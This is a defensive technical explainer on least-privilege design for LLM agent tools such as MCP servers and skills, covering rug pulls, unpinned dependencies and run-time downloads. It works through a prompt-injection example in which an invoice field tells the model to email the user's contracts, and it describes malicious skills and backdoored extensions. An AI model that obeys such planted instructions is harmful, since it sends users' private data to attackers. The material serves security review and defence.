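# Least-privilege design for LLM agent tools: self-contained components, no downloads at run time and controlled updates

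## How LLM agents run tools, and what least privilege asks of them

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that lets an LLM choose and carry out actions by calling tools. The model picks a tool, the program runs it, and the model reads the result and picks again, often over many steps. Tools can search mail, edit files, query a database or run commands. Many of them come from someone other than the agent's developer, as servers, skills, plugins or editor extensions that a user installs. Here, "component" means any of these additions.

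Least privilege is a computer security principle from the 1970s that a program should get only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Components for agents often fall well short of this. One that runs on a user's computer can usually do whatever the user can do, and it may also download new code or instructions after the user has approved it. Least-privilege design for agent tools therefore aims to limit what each component can access and to ensure that the approved component is the one that runs.

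### One tool call, step by step

Many components offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol, either on the user's machine or over the network. The worked example here is an imagined invoice reader, a local MCP server that reads PDF invoices in one folder and returns the supplier, date and amount.

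The agent's application starts the invoice reader before the model receives any description of it, using a command stored in the application's configuration. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for local servers, the client (the part of the application that talks to the server) launches the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over the server's standard input and output, one message per line. Under the protocol's base rules, a server that needs a password or key should take it from its environment. The new process normally runs under the user's account, as the application does. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises applications to warn users of this, since a local server has the same privileges as the client.

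Next the client asks what the server offers, with a request named `tools/list`. Older versions of the protocol put an opening handshake first; the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed it in the July 2026 release, so that each request now carries its own version number and stands alone. The server replies with its tool definitions. A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description and a list of parameters, and for the invoice reader it might look like this:

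```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "description": "Read one PDF invoice and return its supplier, date and amount.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": { "type": "string", "description": "File name in the invoice folder" }
    },
    "required": ["file"]
  }
}
```

The application then combines the definitions from all its connected servers into one list for the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. Suppose the user asks what a paper supplier charged in March. The model writes a short structured request containing the name `read_invoice` and the argument `march-014.pdf`. The application then takes over and can ask the user before acting on the request. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the form of interaction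 to each application.

If nobody objects, the client sends the request to the server as `tools/call`. The invoice reader opens the file, extracts the text and looks for the three values. The tool's parameter list limits what the model can send, but the protocol does not control what the code behind `read_invoice` then does. The operating system normally checks only whether the user's account may do what the code attempts.

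The server returns the result as text or structured data, and the application adds it to the conversation. The model reads it alongside the user's question and either replies or calls another tool.

### What runs as code and what the model reads

A single tool call thus involves both code, which a processor executes, and text, which the model reads and may act on. The kinds of component differ in how they mix the two.

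| Component | Runs as code | Text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Tool built into the agent | A function in the agent's own program | Its definition and its output |
| Local MCP server | The server and all its dependencies, on the user's machine | Tool definitions and output |
| Remote MCP server | The server, on its operator's machine | Tool definitions and output |
| Skill | Any scripts in the folder that the agent runs | The instruction file, reference documents and script output |
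| Plugin or editor extension | Whatever programs the bundle contains | Any definitions or instruction files in the bundle |

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a short metadata header followed by written instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires no other files, but the folder can also include scripts, reference documents and templates. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill for PDF files, in which the header states when the skill applies and the body instructs the model to run `extract.py`, a script included in the skill, on the user's file. The script's access depends on the product that runs it. According to the paper, the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (an enforced boundary on files, processes and network) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges in the coding agent Claude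 Code, which has since added isolation modes.

"Plugin" has the loosest meaning of these terms. In coding agents and editors it usually means an installable bundle, which may hold skills, MCP servers and ordinary code, so a reviewer has to assess each part according to its type. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 were much narrower. Each one consisted of a typed description of a web service, the model could only make the calls in that description, and no plugin code ran on the user's machine. OpenAI also reviewed each plugin before publication. Li and colleagues treat this as the safest of the designs they compare, but report that few developers or users adopted it, partly because it could express so little. OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024.

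They credit MCP with a partial separation between instructions and data, since the model fills in typed parameters instead of following free-form directions. That is fair for what the model sends, but the separation is much weaker for what it receives, because a tool's description is free text meant to influence what the model does next.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) about computers shared by many people who should not all have the same authority. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles, which they offered as lessons from experience because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws.

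Least privilege, the sixth of the eight principles, says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. If someone misuses a privilege, investigators also need to audit only the programs that held it. The principle suits a component with one fixed job well, but a general-purpose agent is hard to restrict because nobody knows its task until the user types it.

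Three companion principles matter for agent components. The first is to deny by default, meaning that a system should start from no access and list what it permits. Saltzer and Schroeder called this fail-safe defaults and traced it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that mistakes in an allow list are noticed quickly, because a missing entry stops the program from working. When an entry is missing from a block list, everything still works, so the hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

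Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, which matters for components that download when they start. Remembering the result of a check saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted proposals to do so "examined skeptically", and remembered results updated whenever the authority behind them changes.

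Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple. Flaws that allow improper access to a file do not show up in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not attempt such access. Somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little of it. For the same reason, no reviewer will read all the code in a component with several hundred dependencies.

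### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The invoice reader needs only read access to one folder. Because it runs under the user's account, it can usually also open the user's other documents, the browser's stored data and the private keys for remote servers, and it can connect to any address on the internet, even though nobody decided to grant it this access.

Permissions of this sort are called ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, defined it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compared it to a building whose doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone who is allowed through. Unix file permissions work like this. A program requests a file without presenting a credential for that particular file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. The invoice reader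 makes the same kind of request to open an invoice as to open a private key, so the operating system has no basis for treating the two differently.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how such authority can go wrong even when no program is malicious. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users ran a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

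Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output routine was correct when first written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. A new system call let programs choose between the two, but this helped only until programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler could write debugging output only to a file that the user had the right to hand over.

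The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes a modern form of this problem. An MCP proxy server connects many clients to one outside service under a single identity belonging to the proxy. The user approves the proxy once, and the service stores a cookie in the browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the resulting access code goes to the attacker, whose client the user never approved. The guidance therefore requires the proxy to obtain and record consent separately for each client.

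Hardy also briefly mentioned a related problem, which is that a program gets all the authority of the user who runs it. Trojan horses depend on this. A malicious invoice reader would be a Trojan horse, because once it is running it can use the user's authority without deceiving anyone further. An honest invoice reader can still play a part in a confused-deputy attack, and so can the agent that uses it.

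### Prompt injection

The attacker in Hardy's story could get in only through a file name in one parameter. An LLM agent gives attackers far more ways in, because the model takes instructions from text, and much of the text it reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the model reads, and that text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

Suppose a fraudulent supplier sends an invoice whose company name field contains an instruction to the model to find the user's contracts and email them to a certain address. The attacker doesn't need to change the invoice reader's code, because the tool normally returns whatever text is in that field. The model receives this text in the same conversation as the user's question. If it follows the instruction, the agent's file and mail tools find and send the contracts, each working correctly and with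 authority that the user really has.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that nobody can simply switch this behaviour off, because agents need it. A tool description is only useful if it changes what the agent does, and an agent should adjust its plan when it finds that one bug report depends on another. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

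Christodorescu and colleagues see the closest older problem as dynamic code loading, in which a program takes in further code while it runs. Web browsers do this on almost every page, so they restrict which sources may supply scripts, isolate one site's data from another's, and check that a third-party script has not changed since the site's developer approved it. Agents lack good equivalents for instructions. It is hard to establish where a sentence in the model's context came from, and a model trained to rank some instructions above others does not always do so. Because a guard that refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still lets an attacker exploit the remaining 1%, Christodorescu and colleagues favour enforcement outside the model, through access control and isolation that behave the same way every time. Operating systems already provide such mechanisms for a component's code, though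 controlling the text the model reads is a harder problem.

### The gap between check and use

A program or a person establishes at time *t*₁ that a file, an address or a permission is acceptable, and a program relies on that finding at a later time *t*₂. The interval between the two is the check-to-use gap. If someone else can alter the file, address or permission during that gap, the check gives no assurance about the action it was supposed to protect. Security engineers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

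The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives the example of a client that looks up an attacker's domain name, finds that it points to a harmless public address, and approves the connection. When the client connects a moment later, it looks the name up again, and by then the name points to a machine inside the company's own network. The guidance suggests keeping the address from the first lookup and using it for the connection. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks concerns the same gap between check and use.

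With agent components, the gap between check and use can last for months. Somebody checks the component once, by reviewing it or clicking to approve it, and every later run is a use. Li and colleagues count this single, lasting approval among the most serious structural weaknesses of skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and in the sample code that accompanies the protocol's overview, the application fetches a changed list and passes it to the model without involving the user. A confirmation prompt at each call narrows the gap less than it seems to, because it can show the tool's name and arguments but not whether the code behind that name is still the code that somebody reviewed.

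A designer can close such a gap by preventing the approved item from changing or by repeating the check at the moment of use. Either method can work for a component's code, instructions and settings, because these exist at the time of approval and a reviewer can examine them. Neither helps with the invoices, which arrive later from people the reviewer does not know. An invoice reader whose files never change can still open a malicious PDF, and what happens then depends on the permissions that it and the agent hold.

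## Why anything loaded after approval widens what an attacker controls

After approval, some components download a helper program when they start, replace themselves with newer versions, or read settings or instructions from a web address. Each of these is a run-time fetch, which means the component loads code, instructions or settings from outside the approved files while it starts or runs. A run-time fetch lets someone other than the user change what the component does, and the changed component keeps the permissions the user gave the old one.

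### From one approval to many possible attackers

An approval can cover only what existed when it was given. If a reviewer reads every file in the invoice reader's package, and one file contains a command to download a PDF library, the reviewer has read the command but not the library it will download next month.

Whoever supplies that library can therefore change the component's behaviour without touching any file the reviewer read. Li and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration of this by SafeDep, a software security company. It used a Python feature that lets a script list its own dependencies, and the script named a package without pinning it to an exact version. At review time the package was harmless or did not yet exist, so there was no malicious file for a reviewer to find. The attacker publishes a malicious version later, and the launcher `uv run` installs it the next time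 the script runs, without telling the user.

A change that makes a component malicious after approval is called a rug pull. The new behaviour runs with the old permissions. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for stronger checks on MCP tools, the user sees no new prompt because a typical client records that the user approved a tool with a certain name, but does not compare the tool's full definition with the approved one before each call. In its example, the provider of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool keeps the version number at 1.0 while adding code that searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds.

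The user's possible attackers therefore include everyone who can alter something the component will load. For most components, that means the publisher, the maintainers of its dependencies, the registry that distributes it, the owner of any web address it reads, and anyone who breaks into their accounts or build systems. Most of them will never attack anyone, but the user depends on all of them staying honest and secure for as long as the component is installed.

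Published components change often. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had more than one version by August 2026. Just over half had changed their description, packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. About 370 servers kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify installed clients of such a move.

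Kraishan expects most of the 370 moves to be routine migrations and does not call them malicious. Many silent changes only reword descriptions, and a new registry entry does not by itself alter a copy already on a user's disk. But the registry does not record tool definitions, so the count misses any change to the text that most affects the model.

### Counting the parties

A simple model shows how the risk grows with the number of people involved. Let *N* be the number of parties who can each change the component on their own, and let *p* be the probability that an attacker compromises any given one of them within a year. Each party gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If compromises are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one compromise is

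1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the invoice reader fetches its dependencies again each time it starts. It then depends on 82 parties: its publisher, the registry and 80 dependency maintainers. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.999⁸², or about 7.9%. If the publisher instead ships every dependency inside the package, only the publisher and the registry can change it later, and the chance falls to about 0.2%. A dependency that was already malicious when the publisher built the package would still be included.

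Both inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to *p*:

| Yearly chance for each party | 82 parties | 2 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 56% | 2.0% |

The ratio between the columns is much steadier, at about 40 in the upper rows and 28 in the last, so we can be more confident in the comparison between the two designs than in any single percentage.

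Eighty maintainers is high but plausible for one small tool. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that installing an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, wrote 44 Python modules to replace popular libraries, which removed 88 indirect dependencies maintained by 128 accounts. Those totals cover all 44 modules, so one component would normally have fewer. The npm study had fewer maintainers than packages and the Python study had more, so a reviewer can't infer *N* from the number of packages and has to count the accounts that can publish.

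Even finding the packages a skill depends on is difficult. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.43 million skills, found that about 72% of the npm packages and 73% of the Python packages entered a skill through other skills it reused. A reviewer who reads only the first skill will not see these packages.

The model's weakest assumption is that packages are compromised independently. On 4 August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they used the account to spread a worm that stole publishing credentials and moved on to other maintainers, reaching more than 430 packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes how the worm automatically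 put a backdoor in every other package the maintainer could publish. Microsoft found packages from several unrelated publishers among those affected.

If each party's yearly chance of compromise is 0.1%, whatever the cause, clustering of this kind lowers the chance of at least one compromise, because several happen in the same year. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all 82 were always compromised in the same year, to 8.2%, if no two ever were, so 7.9% is close to the maximum. But a worm raises *p*, since even a careful maintainer can be infected through a package published by someone outside the 82. It may also give one attacker control of dozens of the invoice reader's dependencies at once, which the formula counts the same as control of one.

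### Permissions and time

A compromise harms the user only if the component loads the bad version, and the harm depends on what the component can access. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato built a skill presented as an image-to-GIF converter. According to Li and colleagues, its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking output. The converter could do this because installing it gave it the same authority as any other skill.

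The ChainDrop worm looked for publishing tokens, cloud credentials and other secrets, and scanned the file system. The invoice reader needs none of these secrets, but if it ran under the user's account, it could collect many of them. If it had access only to the invoice folder and no network connection, the same malicious release could still report a false amount or return text intended to mislead the model, but it could not read the user's private keys or send anything out itself.

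The risk also depends on how often a component fetches its dependencies. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases in package registries and found that they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the removal time was known. If the invoice reader fetches its dependencies once a day at a random time, it has about a 13% chance of doing so during a given 3.1-hour window. Combined with the illustrative 7.9% chance that a bad version appears, this gives the user roughly a 1% chance of loading it. A component that fetches every hour is certain to fetch during that window.

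A malicious package can do lasting damage even if it is available only briefly, because the attacker still has any stolen keys after the registry removes it, and users still have the copies they installed. Li and colleagues report that a malicious skill was installed more than 1.7 million times during July 2026. The hosting platforms took it down within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories. If a component reads from an attacker's own web address, there may be no registry that can remove the content.

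### Downloads, updates and remote configuration

Most run-time fetches are of three kinds. A downloaded program is code the component fetches and runs in addition to its approved files. An automatic update replaces the approved files with a newer version. Remote configuration leaves the code unchanged but supplies values or text that determine what the existing code or the model does.

| Mechanism | Who controls it | When it takes effect | What a reviewer can see |
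|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded program | Whoever controls the web address or package name in the download command | When the component runs the download, often at every start | The command and today's copy of the program, but not later copies |
| Automatic update | Whoever can publish under the component's name, including a thief with the publisher's account | When the updater installs the new version, which then stays on disk | The approved version in full, and a new version only once it exists |
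| Remote configuration | Whoever runs the server that supplies it | At the next read, possibly in the middle of a session | The code that reads the settings, but not the values the server will send later |

Comparing file digests detects only some of what loads after approval. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes it. The comparison reveals an automatic update because the update changes the approved files. It can miss a downloaded program that runs from a temporary folder, and it misses remote configuration that never reaches the disk. The files of brand-landingpage, a test skill that The Hacker News (2026) reported on, also stayed the same while an outside page supplied the payload.

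In an ordinary program, remote configuration often has limits that a reviewer can check. A setting that chooses between two date formats can do nothing else, and the code for both is in the package. That limit disappears if the setting can contain a command to run or an address to send data to. It also disappears if the fetched text goes to a model, because the reviewer has no list of possible behaviours to read. One new sentence of instructions can lead the agent to do anything its tools allow, so a reviewer should treat remote instructions as strictly as remote code.

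Remote MCP servers give a reviewer the least to inspect. The operator can change the program, the tool definitions and the results on its own machine, and the user has no program files to compare. Voice assistants had this problem earlier. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills that found, among other things, changes to the software behind a skill after its approval.

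### Trust in the publisher

One objection is that the user already trusts the publisher. Anyone who installs the invoice reader runs its publisher's code with the full authority of the account. A publisher who wanted to steal files could have done so in the first version, so letting the same publisher supply the next one seems to make little difference.

That is largely right about a publisher who was malicious from the start and a user who never reads code. It does not cover the 80 dependency maintainers, whom the user has probably never heard of, or an attacker who takes over the publisher's account. *A Difference Without a Distinction* tested a rule that accepts new releases only from accounts that published the package before. The study could identify the publisher of 21 malicious npm releases, 10 of them by inference. The rule let all 21 through because the attackers had used accounts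 that met this condition. The first ChainDrop releases also carried valid signed records of their origin, because the attackers had sent them through the project's normal release process.

A publisher can also add malicious code to a package that was previously harmless. The security company Koi examined postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email with about 1,500 downloads a week. Fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. According to Koi, the developer had copied the official server of the email service Postmark and published it under the same name, so some users may have trusted the package because they thought it came from Postmark. Still, a careful review of any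 earlier version would not have found the extra line. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies already installed.

Popularity is not much help in deciding which publishers to trust. Kraishan found almost no correlation across 14,353 servers between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses a scanner flagged, although only 56% of the flagged items in a hand-checked sample were real. The extra risk from later changes may be small if a publisher has few dependencies, well-protected accounts and a careful release process.

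### Prompt injection as an easier route

An attacker who can send the user a fraudulent invoice may not need to compromise any software. If the model will follow instructions in that invoice, blocking run-time downloads might seem to add little protection, because the attacker still has an easier way to control the model.

For an attacker, malicious code has advantages over prompt injection. An injected instruction works only if the model follows it, and only through the agent's tools. The user may also see the resulting call and refuse it. Code in a component can act without the model as soon as the component starts, before there is a tool call to refuse, and it can use everything the account can reach. Li and colleagues point out that a skill's script runs outside the model's context, so the model receives only the script's output. One bad release can also reach every installation that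 fetches it, whereas a fraudulent invoice reaches only the agents that read it.

The defences differ too, since a filter that looks for suspicious text in invoices will not detect a change to a PDF library. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states as a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem depends on Chu's definition of layers as having separate trust boundaries, which real attacks often cross. For instance, a compromised invoice reader could put a prompt injection into its own output.

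The objection has some force for an agent that reads mail from strangers and has broad access to files and email, because removing run-time fetches would still leave most of that agent's exposure to prompt injection. Narrower permissions would reduce the damage from both run-time fetches and prompt injection.

### Known flaws in frozen software

Software that never changes also becomes less safe in one respect, because people keep finding flaws in it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) estimates a median of about 71 months between the release of the first vulnerable version of an npm package and publication of the flaw. A copy frozen today therefore probably contains flaws that will be published only years from now, when attackers can read about them too. Components can still be updated without run-time fetches, but each new version should wait for somebody's approval, with a faster route for urgent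 security fixes.

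## Finding the code a component can load later

Most run-time fetches of code leave a trace in the approved files or in the settings of the application that runs them, such as a command, a package name, a web address or an update option. A reviewer can use these traces to list each piece of code that a component can load later. Each entry should record what the code is, where it comes from, who can change it there and when a change takes effect.

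The search is easiest in the order things run, starting with the launch command, then scripts, source code and dependencies. The updater comes last because it often belongs to the editor or agent rather than the component. A remote MCP server needs only one line, giving its address and operator, because its code never reaches the user's machine.

| Route | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
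| Launch command | The application's MCP configuration | `npx`, `uvx` or `docker run` without an exact version |
| Inline Python dependencies | The top of each Python script | A comment block that opens with `# /// script` |
| Piped install script | SKILL.md, the README and any setup script | `curl` or `wget` sending its output to a shell |
| Install hook | `package.json`, in the component and in each dependency | `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` entries |
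| Download on first use | Source code | Web addresses, download calls, files made executable |
| Indirect dependency | The dependency list and lock file | Version ranges, or no lock file at all |
| Self-update | Editor or agent settings, and source code | Automatic update options and version checks |

A text search produces a rough first list:

```sh
grep -rnE 'npx|uvx|uv run|docker run|pip install|npm install|curl|wget|git clone|/// script|postinstall' .
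```

The reviewer should run it on the component's folder and on the application's configuration, which usually contains the launch command. It will return many harmless lines and miss some dangerous ones, so somebody still has to read the results and the code around them.

### Launch commands

Suppose the publisher's instructions tell users to add this entry to their agent's configuration:

```json
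{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoice-reader": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/invoice-reader"]
    }
  }
}
```

The program `npx`, which comes with npm, runs a package by name and downloads it first if it is not already on the machine. It normally prompts before installing, but the `-y` option skips the prompt. The entry gives no version, so npm uses the release the publisher has currently tagged as the latest. Recent versions of npm also check the registry for a newer release when the server restarts, while some older versions keep running the saved copy.

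The Python equivalent, `uvx`, takes the newest release on the first run and then reuses the saved copy until somebody asks for another version or clears or refreshes the cache. Two colleagues with identical configuration files can therefore be running different code, and a rebuilt laptop may get a release that nobody in the office has seen. Container images have a similar problem. A tag such as `latest` can be moved to a different image, and a machine without a local copy downloads whichever image the tag points to at the time.

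Adding an exact version, as in `@example/invoice-reader@1.4.2`, fixes the version of that package but not the versions of its dependencies. When npm installs a published package, it ignores any `package-lock.json` inside it and chooses dependency versions within the ranges the publisher allowed. npm does follow `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, which a publisher can include instead. Unless the reviewer finds that file, a launch command with an exact version should still get a second inventory line for the dependencies.

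A launch command that doesn't specify a version can run code the user never approved. In September 2025, users who had approved a harmless version of the email server postmark-mcp and started it by its bare name could receive a version that copied their email to the developer. Koi found the malicious line of code after its monitoring flagged a change in the package's behaviour between versions. Jia and colleagues found that a skill called aegis-research-lab still named postmark-mcp after the package was deleted from npm, and that other skills in the same repository depended on that skill without mentioning the server.

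### Scripts, instructions and install hooks

The dependency list in SafeDep's demonstration is a comment at the top of a Python script. It takes effect under `uv run` but not under plain `python`. The reviewer therefore has to read both the script and the command that starts it, which in a skill is often a line in SKILL.md.

Piped installation is easier to spot. A command such as `curl https://example.com/install.sh | bash` downloads a script and passes it straight to the shell, normally without leaving a copy on disk to examine. The web server can change the script at any time or send different scripts to different visitors. Variants that save the file first, or use `wget` or PowerShell's download commands, belong on the same line of the inventory. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example from a skill's `install-deps.sh`. The script checks whether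 it can gain administrator rights without a password, then downloads an installer from GitHub and runs it with those rights.

Install hooks are less visible because no instruction mentions them. A package's `package.json` can name a command for npm to run before or after installation, and so can the `package.json` of every package it depends on. In February 2026 an attacker with a stolen publishing token released version 2.3.0 of the command-line program of Cline, a coding agent. The program still worked, but the attacker had added a `postinstall` entry that installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate agent, without asking the user. Users downloaded the release roughly 4,000 times in the about eight hours before the maintainers replaced it. Earlier that month a security researcher had described how someone could steal the project's publishing credentials by planting a prompt injection in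 the title of a GitHub issue, which the project's AI triage bot would read.

A skill's written instructions need more attention than its installer. An agent framework does not normally run `install.sh` automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill and can issue any command it finds there. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often risky commands appear in each place. They copied all of ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, in March 2026, when it held 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors. Of those skills, 44.3% contained executable code.

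The researchers searched the installers and SKILL.md files with twelve text patterns, covering piped downloads, installation with administrator rights, disabled certificate checks and similar commands. They searched SKILL.md twice, once under headings about installation or setup and once throughout. One researcher then read every SKILL.md match for a download piped into a shell, and a second independently labelled a random sample of those matches. For the other patterns, they labelled up to 30 matches per pattern and location. They counted a match as genuine only if following the document as written would run the command. They then used the share of genuine matches for each pattern to calculate a corrected estimate for the registry.

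| Location | Skills matching a pattern | Estimated skills with a genuine risky instruction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer scripts | 102 | 40 | 33 to 48 |
| Install or setup sections of SKILL.md | 707 | 266 | 259 to 271 |
| Anywhere in SKILL.md | 3,440 | 910 | 878 to 940 |

Of the 910 skills with a risky instruction, 266 have one in the installation section, so about 70% have it only elsewhere. A scanner that reads only installers would miss nearly all of them. The correction matters because one pattern, for commands that put a secret into an environment variable, produced 2,232 of the 3,440 matches, mostly from security warnings and placeholder text. The researchers checked 93 matches for that pattern and two others, and none was genuine.

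The counts for piped downloads are exact because one of the researchers read every case, confirming 445 of 727 skills. Under installation headings, 95% of the matches were genuine, compared with 48% elsewhere in the file, so a reviewer short of time can start with those headings. Li, Guo and colleagues describe all of these as exposure rather than execution, since a documented command runs only if the model issues it.

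### Programs downloaded on first use

Some components are small because they leave out their largest parts and download them when they are first needed. A browser automation tool may download a browser the first time it opens a page, and a text-recognition library may download a trained model the first time it processes a scanned image. A reviewer who installs such a component and tries it once may not trigger the download, and so may see no network traffic.

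The reviewer should search the source for web addresses and functions that download files, then check what the program does with each file. A downloaded logo is fairly harmless, but a file can introduce new code if the program marks it as executable, imports it as a module, or passes it to a function such as `eval` that runs text as code. Loading a trained model can also run code, because some file formats, including Python's pickle format, allow it. The inventory should list each download's address and the condition that triggers it.

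Text search is weakest at finding code that a component loads later. Liu and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled by hand, and examined the 11 vulnerable skills it missed. Some built their web addresses by joining pieces of text, so no complete address appeared in the code. Others acted only under certain conditions, or described the harmful step in innocent-sounding language. Deliberately unreadable code is a related problem, and a reviewer who can't work out what a file does should record it as unresolved. One skill in Liu and colleagues' dataset, a dependency manager for Python and Node.js with 5,124 npm downloads, left its own dependencies unpinned, fetched configuration scripts while running, and contained encoded code that added install hooks to the packages it managed.

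### Indirect dependencies

A component's dependency list names only the packages its author chose. Those packages have their own dependencies, which form a tree. Most lists give version ranges instead of exact versions. In npm, `^3.2.0` accepts any release from 3.2.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. One such range anywhere in the tree is enough to let in new code. A lock file records the exact version of everything in the tree, so the reviewer should check that one exists and that the install command uses those versions. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 2,966 of the 4,259 ClawHub skills with npm dependencies (69.6%) had no lock file. They put lock-file use in mainstream npm projects at over 90%.

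Skills make this harder because they have no standard place to declare dependencies. Jia and colleagues collected skills on 6 June 2026 from SkillsMP, an index of public skill files on GitHub. Only 1.40% had a header field that could list dependencies, yet more than a third depended on a package, another skill or an outside service. These dependencies appeared in installation commands, prose and code, so Jia and colleagues wrote SkillDepAnalyzer to extract them. On 500 skills labelled by two researchers, it scored 0.93 for packages on the F1 measure, which combines missed and false findings on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of five ordinary dependency scanners scored 0.58, so a clean report from such a scanner is weak evidence about a skill's dependencies.

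| What the skill depends on directly | Skills | Share of 1,434,046 |
|---|---|---|
| A software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| An outside service, such as an MCP server | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| Any of the three | 524,802 | 36.60% |

Reuse of other skills is the least common of the three but can bring in the most code. For half of the skills, following the links added at most 50% to the number of direct dependencies. For the top 1%, it added at least 130 times the number of direct dependencies. In an extreme case, a skill called windows-95-web-designer names three other skills and no packages, but following those links leads to 1,754 packages. Such skills tend to hand each part of a job to a more specialised skill, so they look short and harmless when read alone.

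The same pattern appeared with axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, which attackers are known to have compromised. Of the 3,413 skills whose dependencies included axios, 3,345 got it only through another dependency. When the researchers checked such cases by hand, they found installation commands that didn't specify a version and so install whatever release the registry offers at the time. The skills were exposed to a malicious copy if somebody ran the command while that copy was available, but the count doesn't show how many, if any, installed one.

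Piped installers and other remote code also spread through reuse. A search for text patterns that suggest a skill downloads and runs something flagged 6,097 skills, and 3,888 of them had the pattern only in a skill they reused. Jia and colleagues treat these matches as reasons to look closer, not as confirmed flaws, and the ClawHub figures show how many such matches can be false. A reviewer building the inventory therefore has to open every reused skill and repeat the search there, keeping a list of those already visited because about 30% of skills with dependencies lead into a loop in which skills refer to one another.

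### Extensions, plugins and agents that update themselves

A component may contain no sign that it is updated automatically. Editors usually control updates to their extensions, and many agents also replace their own program files. The reviewer has to look for the update option in the application's settings, find out which marketplace or server it uses, and check the component's source for a second updater.

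In the clearest recent case, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor served tampered copies of the official extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It served these copies, versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Users had approved a well-known extension from its normal source. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting, and that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if nobody opened it. Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, credits the discovery to Phorion, a company that sells computer security software.

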